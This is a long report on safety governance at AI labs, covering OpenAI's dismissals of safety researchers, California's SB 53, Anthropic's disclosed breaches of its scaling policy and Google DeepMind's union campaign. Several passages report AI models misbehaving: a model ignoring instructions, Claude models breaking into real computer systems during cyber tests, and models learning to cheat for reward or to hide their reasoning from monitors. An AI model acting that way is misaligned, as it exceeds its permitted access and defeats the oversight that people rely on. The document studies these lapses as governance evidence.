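Later that month the new safeguards failed to contain a model, and OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. These researchers succeeded where the two employees had not, although their job protection was presumably no better. The Hugging Face incident had made a bad release much more damaging to the company. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly found in their interviews that public scandals gave ethics staff more power. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for cancelling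 the release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company found that Astra frequently ignored instructions, which would also make it hard to sell. OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price.

In late October OpenAI reported that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This gives some support to the employees who had wanted better monitoring even if it meant a delay. A replay is weaker evidence than a test on an incident nobody had seen before, because engineers who know how a breach happened can build a monitor that catches it.

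The stricter policies did not satisfy David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He resigned in October and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. The Indian newspaper *Mint* quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He blamed a culture of confident people who expect to solve problems as they come up. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Before anyone builds much more capable models, he also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

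OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and by October it could cite examples of both.

Robinson had to write up the safety work for each launch, so he could see how it was fitted around releases. He complained mainly about the company's pace and attitude, which its leaders set, and he did not blame engineers for disobeying a cautious policy. Once he had decided to leave, the threat of dismissal could no longer affect him, but leaving also ended any influence he had over the next safety report.

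### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers who had worked on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend) for mishandling sensitive information outside the company's procedures. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. The BBC, in a report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, said it understood that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, but gave no source.

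About a week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, sets out what each of them says the company told them:

- One had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation. He said OpenAI fired him over the way he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
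- Another had also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- The third said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the company to remove it.

OpenAI answered that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the letter that advanced models need to stay open to monitoring. It also told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once.

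Later in October the Wall Street Journal published a longer account, which the Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. One of the three had been campaigning for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Many current models write out their reasoning in a readable "chain of thought", which makes it easier to notice when a model plans something it shouldn't. He discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also sent it, without company secrets, to an outside safety researcher OpenAI had authorised him to speak to.

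On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear. A week later the company fired all three. They say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and the outside researcher denies leaking any to The Information. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved the messaging app Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with the access to the executive's email in itself, which leaves it unclear what the third researcher did wrong.

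If OpenAI's account is right, the three broke a safety policy in a sense, because a rule that keeps model designs secret is partly a security measure against theft. They would have worked around it to get more outside scrutiny of the models, not to get a product out sooner. If the researchers are right, OpenAI used the rule to punish people who had objected to the company's direction.

A third possibility, between these two, is that the researcher who dealt with METR crossed a line he couldn't see, which would be slippage rather than resistance. This is plausible because over the summer OpenAI had told staff to cooperate with outside investigators but had also wanted to keep its designs from them. A vice-president was worried about protecting intellectual property, while the researcher argued internally that METR would not get enough access. The letter included a request for OpenAI "to set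 out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". Disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because a leaker would use them, but he says they are also a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley.

Job protection would clearly have changed the procedure. OpenAI dismissed the three a week after the phone checks and, according to them, never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Under a union contract, it might have had to name the information and defend the dismissals before an arbitrator. If the three really were leaking, that would have been slow and awkward, since it might have meant discussing secret designs at the hearing. It would also have made a pretext much harder to maintain.

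One of the three told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had good reasons, because staff who don't know what the offence was can't be sure of avoiding it.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August.

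### What scarce researchers can win

Some OpenAI researchers have considerable power without any legal protection. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026, Axios) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge their executives and help shape company policy. The best are so scarce that pay packages for a few reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep such researchers.

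Curi gives some examples of what OpenAI's researchers have achieved. The company's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

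In the p × q × L model, a researcher with scarce skills has a small L because a rival will hire her at similar pay, and a small q because her employer doesn't want to lose her. If she criticises the company openly (p = 1), with a 2% chance of dismissal and a $50,000 loss if dismissed, her expected loss is $1,000. A law that halved the chance of dismissal would reduce that by only $500. For someone in this position, being able to find a similar job elsewhere already provides most of the security that job protection would.

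High pay alone does not have this effect. If much of her pay is in shares she would lose by leaving, L could be enormous, as Kokotajlo's $2 million suggests. Curi mentions that top researchers get favourable vesting schedules, which set when employees come to own their shares. An employer has less to threaten to take away when shares vest sooner.

A company may accept criticism from a researcher it can't replace, but if she leaks its designs, it could lose more than her work is worth. Other companies may hesitate to hire her because they have secrets too. If a suspected leak raises her chance of dismissal to 80% and her loss to $1 million, and the company is certain to act on its suspicion, her expected loss is $800,000. Phone searches also make detection more likely.

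Curi treats the three dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance for dissent has limits. The limit may concern access to information, since all three had publicly criticised the company or the race to build advanced AI without losing their jobs. One had posted in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does but glad he was allowed to say so. But the three may also have had less bargaining power than the researchers who build the most capable models. If so, the company might have fired them for something it would have forgiven in those researchers.

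A safety researcher who leaves for a good job at a nonprofit may keep most of her influence in public debate, but she loses access to her old employer's test records and its next model. Outside evaluators can get some of that access if companies allow it. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", but excluded model designs from what its own staff should share with them. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings that METR could publish.

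There are reasons to doubt how much the researchers' bargaining power explains. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Curi also reports that executives were responding to a political backlash and had come to expect some regulation anyway. Her examples are about donations and legislation, which don't delay a product's release. The two employees who asked for better monitoring, which might have delayed a release, did not get it.

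### What California law protects

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, forbids retaliation against staff for some reports of danger, though they are still employed at will. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it.

Any employee has protection for reporting a violation of the law, and SB 53 widens what this covers by turning some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken its own framework can therefore report this to the authorities. A developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. In January 2026, OpenAI was the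 only company publicly known to meet both conditions.

Some employees are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

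The table shows who may receive each kind of report.

| Recipient | Report of a legal violation | Report of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protects any employee | Protects staff responsible for safety incidents |
| Another government agency in California | Protects any employee | No protection under SB 53 |
| A superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Protects any employee | Protects staff responsible for safety incidents, if the colleague is one of them too |
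| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| The press or the public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

SB 53 therefore doesn't appear to protect employees who disclose problems to outside evaluators, because an evaluator is normally neither a government authority nor the employee's superior, even when the company has invited it in. The law doesn't protect the evaluators themselves from retaliation either. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors for safety tests, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem.

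SB 53 makes it easier for an engineer to prove retaliation for a protected report. Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues, and the court must consider whether her treatment would deter other employees from speaking up.

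LawAI puts the official penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, which is at most 0.002% of a large developer's revenue. An employee's own lawsuit, with damages and legal fees, is probably a greater deterrent.

The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring at least wrote to the right people. Their claim to protection would be strongest if they reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking its published framework. If they were only generally worried about weak monitoring, they might have to persuade a court that their concern involved a specific catastrophic danger.

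The researcher who campaigned for readable reasoning would have a harder time claiming protection under SB 53. His talks with a board member and a senior executive might count as reports to people with authority over him, but a warning about what future models might become is hard to present as a specific danger. The law would not protect his messages to the outside researcher. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors, but he had already taken his proposal to a board member without such a channel.

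### The federal bill

Congress has been considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November 2026. In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block.

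The bill would protect current and former employees, as well as independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. They could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would need a reasonable belief that the problem existed, but SB 53's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion would not apply. Like SB 53, the bill would ban retaliation without ending at-will employment. Its main purpose is to make it safe to report to the federal government, so it may not do much for an employee who takes a concern to METR.

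The whistleblower bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before January 2027, and someone would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and many of them have promised to investigate technology companies, which may help the bill.

### Staff or executives

The evidence from OpenAI fits resistance by executives better than resistance by staff. Before July 2026, executives turned down requests for more monitoring because of a release date, and the safety staff who left or lost their jobs had mostly been asking for more caution or scrutiny. The main evidence of resistance by staff is the alleged leaks of 2024 and 2026, but the staff involved in both cases deny wrongdoing.

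"Resistance" is a slightly unfair word for what the executives did, since they set the policy and could lawfully make it lax. They also changed course after July, when they paused training and gave up a major release. They would not have done that if they had been determined to avoid safety measures, though they might have done it because they were worried about Congress and the press.

The evidence is also lopsided, because journalists and the researchers who interviewed ethics staff mostly hear from people who are worried. More than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for slower development, and one signatory guessed that this was 8 to 10% of the staff at those companies. Some of those who did not sign presumably agreed with the petition, but very little is known about how the rest treat a safety rule when a launch is due.

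OpenAI's new testing rules would be a good place to look for resistance by mid-level staff, because the rules add work for engineers who have deadlines. The company's records should show whether teams ran the required monitoring, how often they asked for exemptions, and whether the requests became more common as a launch approached. An outside evaluator could learn more about resistance from those records than from another round of interviews with the staff's critics.

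## Anthropic: recorded departures from its own safety policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discloses many of its own failures to follow its safety policy. Most of the evidence from OpenAI is about executives and the staff who criticised them, but Anthropic's disclosures also cover routine work by testers, engineers and reviewers. The company usually explains what went wrong but gives little detail about what anyone knew or wanted at the time, so its disclosures are better evidence that an implementation gap existed than of why it existed.

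### Who answers for the policy

Anthropic adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which deals with catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and gives much of the work to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets unclear wording and handles reports of non-compliance. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and the officer approve it. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

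Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name, either to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. A board member must be able to receive reports about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to update the board every quarter and to protect whoever made the report from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. That would rule out the kind of agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI.

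These promises have limits. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the detailed reporting procedure covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), and separate policies cover other misconduct. The promise against retaliation also leaves at-will employment in place. California's SB 53 might help an engineer who lost her job after making a report, but a footnote in version 3.0 of the RSP (2026) leaves compliance with that law to separate documents, so breaking the RSP is not automatically illegal.

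### Four breaches in 2024

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it used the log to disclose four ways it had fallen short of the policy's first version. The last column of the table lists evidence that, if found, would point to resistance.

| What the policy required | What staff did | Anthropic's explanation | Evidence that would suggest resistance |
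|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | Finished three days late | The extra time improved the tests | The team delayed the results until after a launch |
| Specified tasks for testing whether a model can work on its own | Used different tasks | The new tasks were a better measure, and the rule was ambiguous | The model had already done worryingly well on the old tasks |
| Enough effort to bring out a model's abilities | Left some basic techniques out of some tests | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | Testers expected the techniques to push a score over the limit |
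| A safety margin for models trained with up to six times the effective computing power | Did not design the tests in one area to establish the margin | Nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence | Testers had a workable method and chose not to use it |

The missing techniques could have affected the results a lot. One was "best-of-N", in which testers let a model attempt a task N times and keep the best answer. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk, but it was assessing its own compliance.

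The missing techniques look like slippage, and probably nobody knew how to follow the rule on the sixfold margin. The delay and the changed tasks are harder to classify. If a research lead chose to finish late because the tests needed more work, she knowingly broke the rule. That is resistance on a strict definition, even though the delay would have improved the tests.

Anthropic then loosened the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months because it thought the old deadline had made teams rush, and it replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. This was sensible if the testers were right about the deadline, but it would also have given a team that had been resisting the deadline what it wanted.

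### The promise to pause

Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a much bigger change by dropping an unconditional commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. It said that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It admitted that this had not happened yet. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a significant lead, or if all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise for a close race with a careless competitor, although it says it may pause anyway.

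Leadership dropped the commitment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so no engineer had to disobey anyone.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect two weeks after the company wrote in its log, on 10 February, that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have triggered further requirements, so the timing is a little awkward. But a complete rewrite presumably took longer than two weeks, and Anthropic had already published a report much like the one it would have needed after crossing the threshold. The rewrite would look worse if internal messages showed that staff expected to miss a required safeguard and that leaders changed the policy to avoid a breach.

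In May Anthropic also changed its threshold for models that help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Leaders who change a threshold are setting policy, which differs from a product manager relabeling a model to escape a rule, even if the result for the model is the same.

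### Eleven months without filters

Other failures happened without any change to the policy. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so reviewers had no record of suspicious messages to check. Anthropic also admitted that many of the outside companies that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers.

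When Anthropic found the gap, it used a Claude model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A setting with an unexpected side effect is very likely slippage. But filters could have interrupted the contractors' work, so someone might have had a reason to leave them off. If an old message showed that an engineer or manager noticed the gap and decided to accept it, the case would be classified as resistance instead.

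A few contractors deliberately breached the same platforms, exploiting a flaw to get an access key and using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Contractors like these are presumably easy to remove, but that did not deter them, perhaps because the chance of detection was small. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip.

### Reviewers who dismissed the warnings

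Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the closest thing to mid-level staff weakening a safety check. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. If a flaw in a task lets the model earn the reward by cheating, the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. Automated monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides whether each warning is right. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings, and flawed tasks stayed in training for longer than they should have.

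By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, and required staff to fix and recertify those before reusing them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally used the models' written reasoning, which could teach models to hide their thinking. The company traced this to several misconfigurations, so it looks like an unintended lapse.

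The reviewers' mistakes probably came from the kind of shortcut that Lipsky described. Someone who sees one false alarm after another will start to expect the next to be false and dismiss it. But a reviewer who wanted a training run to start on time could dismiss the same warnings. Anthropic could compare how often each reviewer dismissed warnings just before a run and at quieter times. If the rate rose from, say, 40% to 70% as the deadline approached, haste would be a better explanation than poor monitors. To show resistance, Anthropic would also need evidence that the reviewers knew the tasks were flawed, such as notes saying so.

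Also in April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual jobs, and most had done so by early summer. Leadership made this change in favour of caution, and it gave engineers who wanted to return to building products a reason to finish the security work. The same incentive could have encouraged them to do only the minimum needed to meet the criteria. A later audit might reveal this if the defences met the criteria but failed in use.

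### The misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The outside company that ran the test environment had left internet access open by mistake. The models' cyber safeguards were switched off so that testers could measure what the models could do. Anthropic admitted that it had relied mostly on the environment being configured correctly and had usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

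According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In the letter, Casar's office questioned whether Anthropic's own systems would ever have found the problem. Anthropic later conceded that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release checks.

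The open connection was most likely slippage by the outside company, and by Anthropic in failing to catch it. If records showed that a manager had refused an engineer's request for a second barrier because of the schedule, that would point towards resistance, but only if a rule required the barrier.

After the disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, but some tasks were still awaiting manual review. Anthropic's leadership made these decisions too, without the old commitment to pause in place. But the pauses were short and covered particular activities rather than the development of more capable models.

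### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI.

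Coxon did not report a breach of the RSP. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead people to "skip steps in the oversight process". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake.

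Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two senior colleagues publicly supported him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Curi described them and other colleagues as still at the company in early October.

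Their continued employment shows that at-will staff can make very alarming public statements about their employer's work without immediately losing their jobs. It is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat an engineer who accused a particular manager of skipping a test. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* quotes him as agreeing with Anthropic's Risk Report that current models pose a low risk. Anthropic was calling for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, so its leaders had little reason to punish the two men. Both also led research teams and probably had the same bargaining power as the scarce researchers at OpenAI.

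A dispute over the August Risk Report is more informative about disagreement on a specific decision. Senior people argued on both sides, and the more cautious side won, so Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Because the argument was among senior people, it doesn't show whether a junior tester would have dared to start it or could have won it.

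### Whether self-reporting works

The case for self-reporting is that Anthropic has disclosed embarrassing facts that outsiders would probably never have found. After discovering the missing filters, it raised its February estimate of the risk from its models. It says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because they revealed alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose, though he was assuming that the company was not leaving out the worst facts.

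Self-reporting can only cover what the company finds, and Anthropic found some of its most serious problems late or with outside help. The policy provides for an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic follows its procedures, but does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so. Even an honest company may have trouble reporting resistance, because managers are no more likely to admit resisting a policy to their employer than to an interviewer.

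Critics also object that a policy doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. It has to publish each change by the day the change takes effect, so it can't rewrite the rules in secret, but this doesn't stop it from removing a rule that has become inconvenient. The objection is strong for the company's leaders but weaker for engineers and product managers, who have to follow whichever version is in force.

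Rewriting the policy can also weaken protection for staff who object. In January 2026, an engineer who believed Anthropic was training a model without the required safeguards could have reported a breach of the RSP. By March, the same facts might not have been a breach, so the reporting procedure and its promise against retaliation might no longer have covered her.

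## Google DeepMind and AI staff under European employment law

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where researchers have more protection from dismissal than their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic in California. This makes it a good place to check whether job protection encourages staff to resist safety policies. But in the disputes that have become public, staff have used petitions, a union campaign and a tribunal claim to demand stricter limits on the use of Google's AI. These disputes were about military contracts, so they provide little evidence of how protected engineers respond to testing rules they dislike.

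### How a British employer can dismiss someone

Until the end of 2026, most British employees need two years' service before they can claim ordinary unfair dismissal. According to the government's guidance page *Unfair dismissal rights*, the requirement falls to six months on 1 January 2027 under the Employment Rights Act 2025. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the shorter period covers any employment that ends on or after that date, so an engineer who joined DeepMind in January 2026 will gain protection as soon as the change takes effect.

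Some employees can claim unfair dismissal without completing a qualifying period, such as those dismissed for whistleblowing (Osborne Clarke, *Qualifying period for unfair dismissal reduced to six months*) or on trade union grounds (Thompsons Solicitors, 2025).

Once an employee qualifies, her employer has to show its main reason for dismissing her. Under section 98 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the reason must relate to conduct, capability or qualifications, redundancy, or a legal bar on doing the job, or be "some other substantial reason". A tribunal then decides whether the employer, given its size and resources, acted reasonably in treating that reason as sufficient. A company as large as Google would struggle to argue that it had nobody available to investigate.

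These rules do little to protect a research lead who openly refuses to run a safety test. Acas, a public body that advises on workplace disputes, lists refusing a lawful and reasonable order as an example of gross misconduct. To follow a fair procedure, the company would still have to investigate and hear her side before deciding. That might take some weeks, but it wouldn't entitle her to keep refusing.

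A product manager who calls a new model an "update" to avoid testing it is a harder case. The company doesn't have to prove bad faith as a prosecutor would, because the tribunal judges whether the company acted reasonably. But it does need some evidence, and one ambiguous label may not be enough. If he did it three times after a written warning, the company's position would be much stronger.

The same test can leave an engineer who objects unprotected. The tribunal does not decide whether she was right about the danger, and her employer may be able to justify dismissing her for the way she raised it. If she qualifies, she can at least ask her employer to state its reason in writing, and from January the qualifying period for this right also falls from two years to six months.

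### What winning a claim is worth

An engineer who wins an unfair dismissal claim can ask the tribunal for her job back, but according to the law firm BTO, tribunals order this in fewer than 2% of successful cases. The money she gets instead is mostly a compensatory award for past and probable future lost earnings. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) gives the current limit on this award as a year's gross pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. The limit will be removed on 1 January 2027. Whistleblowing and discrimination cases already have no limit, as the law firm MFMac (2026) points out.

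The government expects removing the limit to change little for most people, since the vast majority of awards are well below it. AI engineers are an exception because of their high pay. If an engineer on £200,000 a year objects to a launch, loses her job and takes nine months to find an equally good one, she loses £150,000 in pay. With a 50% chance of winning her claim, her expected loss after compensation is about £88,000 under the old limit and £75,000 without it. The difference would be much larger if she also forfeited shares and the tribunal included them in her loss.

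If a rival hires her after a month, she has lost only about £17,000, and the reform makes no difference to her. Tribunals compensate people for losses, so the researchers whose skills are scarce and who can most easily find another job would get the least.

In the p × q × L model, an award reduces L, the loss from dismissal, but only for someone dismissed unfairly. A product manager properly dismissed for skipping a test gets no award, while an engineer dismissed for reporting him may get a large one. British law therefore distinguishes between them better than a rule that makes everyone equally hard to remove, at least when the tribunal can tell which dismissal was unfair.

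### The campaign against military contracts

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders secured a commitment that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology, but it met only once. After staff revolted in 2018 over Project Maven, a US military programme, Google gave up the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

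By 2024 Google was selling cloud services that included DeepMind's technology to several governments and militaries. One contract, Project Nimbus, provided cloud computing to the Israeli government. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter demanding that leaders investigate claims that militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future.

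DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Three months after the letter, four people told TIME that Google had met none of the demands.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed the weapons pledge in February 2025. The push for a union began that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. It accelerated in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. According to a report relayed in Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the contract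 rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models.

In May 2026 the staff behind the campaign asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the weapons pledge. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

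The 98% vote in favour of unionizing was among CWU members at Google DeepMind. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) made clear that nobody had yet balloted the other UK employees, though some headlines, including Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), suggested that the whole UK workforce had voted. The unions have not said how many members they have there. An overwhelming vote among people who had already joined a union is weak evidence of what their colleagues want.

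Google declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through a public mediation body, in a statement carried by Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A CWU official complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot that binds the company. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both those who wanted a union and those who didn't.

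In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a sympathetic account from 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) expected a ballot of about 1,200 London staff. Earlier reports put the number at about 1,000. The unions would need more votes for than against.

Google's leaders made the weapons pledge to limit harm from AI, then withdrew it, and the campaigners were trying to bring it back. Similarly, Anthropic's leaders dropped the promise to pause, but nobody there is known to have organised a union to restore it.

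One of the campaign's demands, an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds, could also protect resistance to a safety policy. The right would cover an engineer who won't help build a targeting system. But if DeepMind wanted to scan customers' conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, an engineer who regarded this as surveillance might claim the same right, and the company might have to find someone else to build the scanner. A clause that named the kinds of work staff could refuse would avoid most of this problem.

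The unions have also discussed "research strikes". According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, staff would stop doing work likely to bring major improvements to products such as the Gemini assistant. This would slow the development of more capable models. Many safety researchers would welcome that slowdown, but the strikes might also delay safety fixes if the same people make them.

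### Two engineers who objected

One DeepMind engineer has tested British job protection. He handed out flyers in the London office that accused Google of supplying "military AI" to forces committing genocide, emailed colleagues about the abandoned pledge, and encouraged them to join a union. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, human resources staff called him in and "actively discouraged" such messages. He distributed more flyers, and he lost his job in September 2025.

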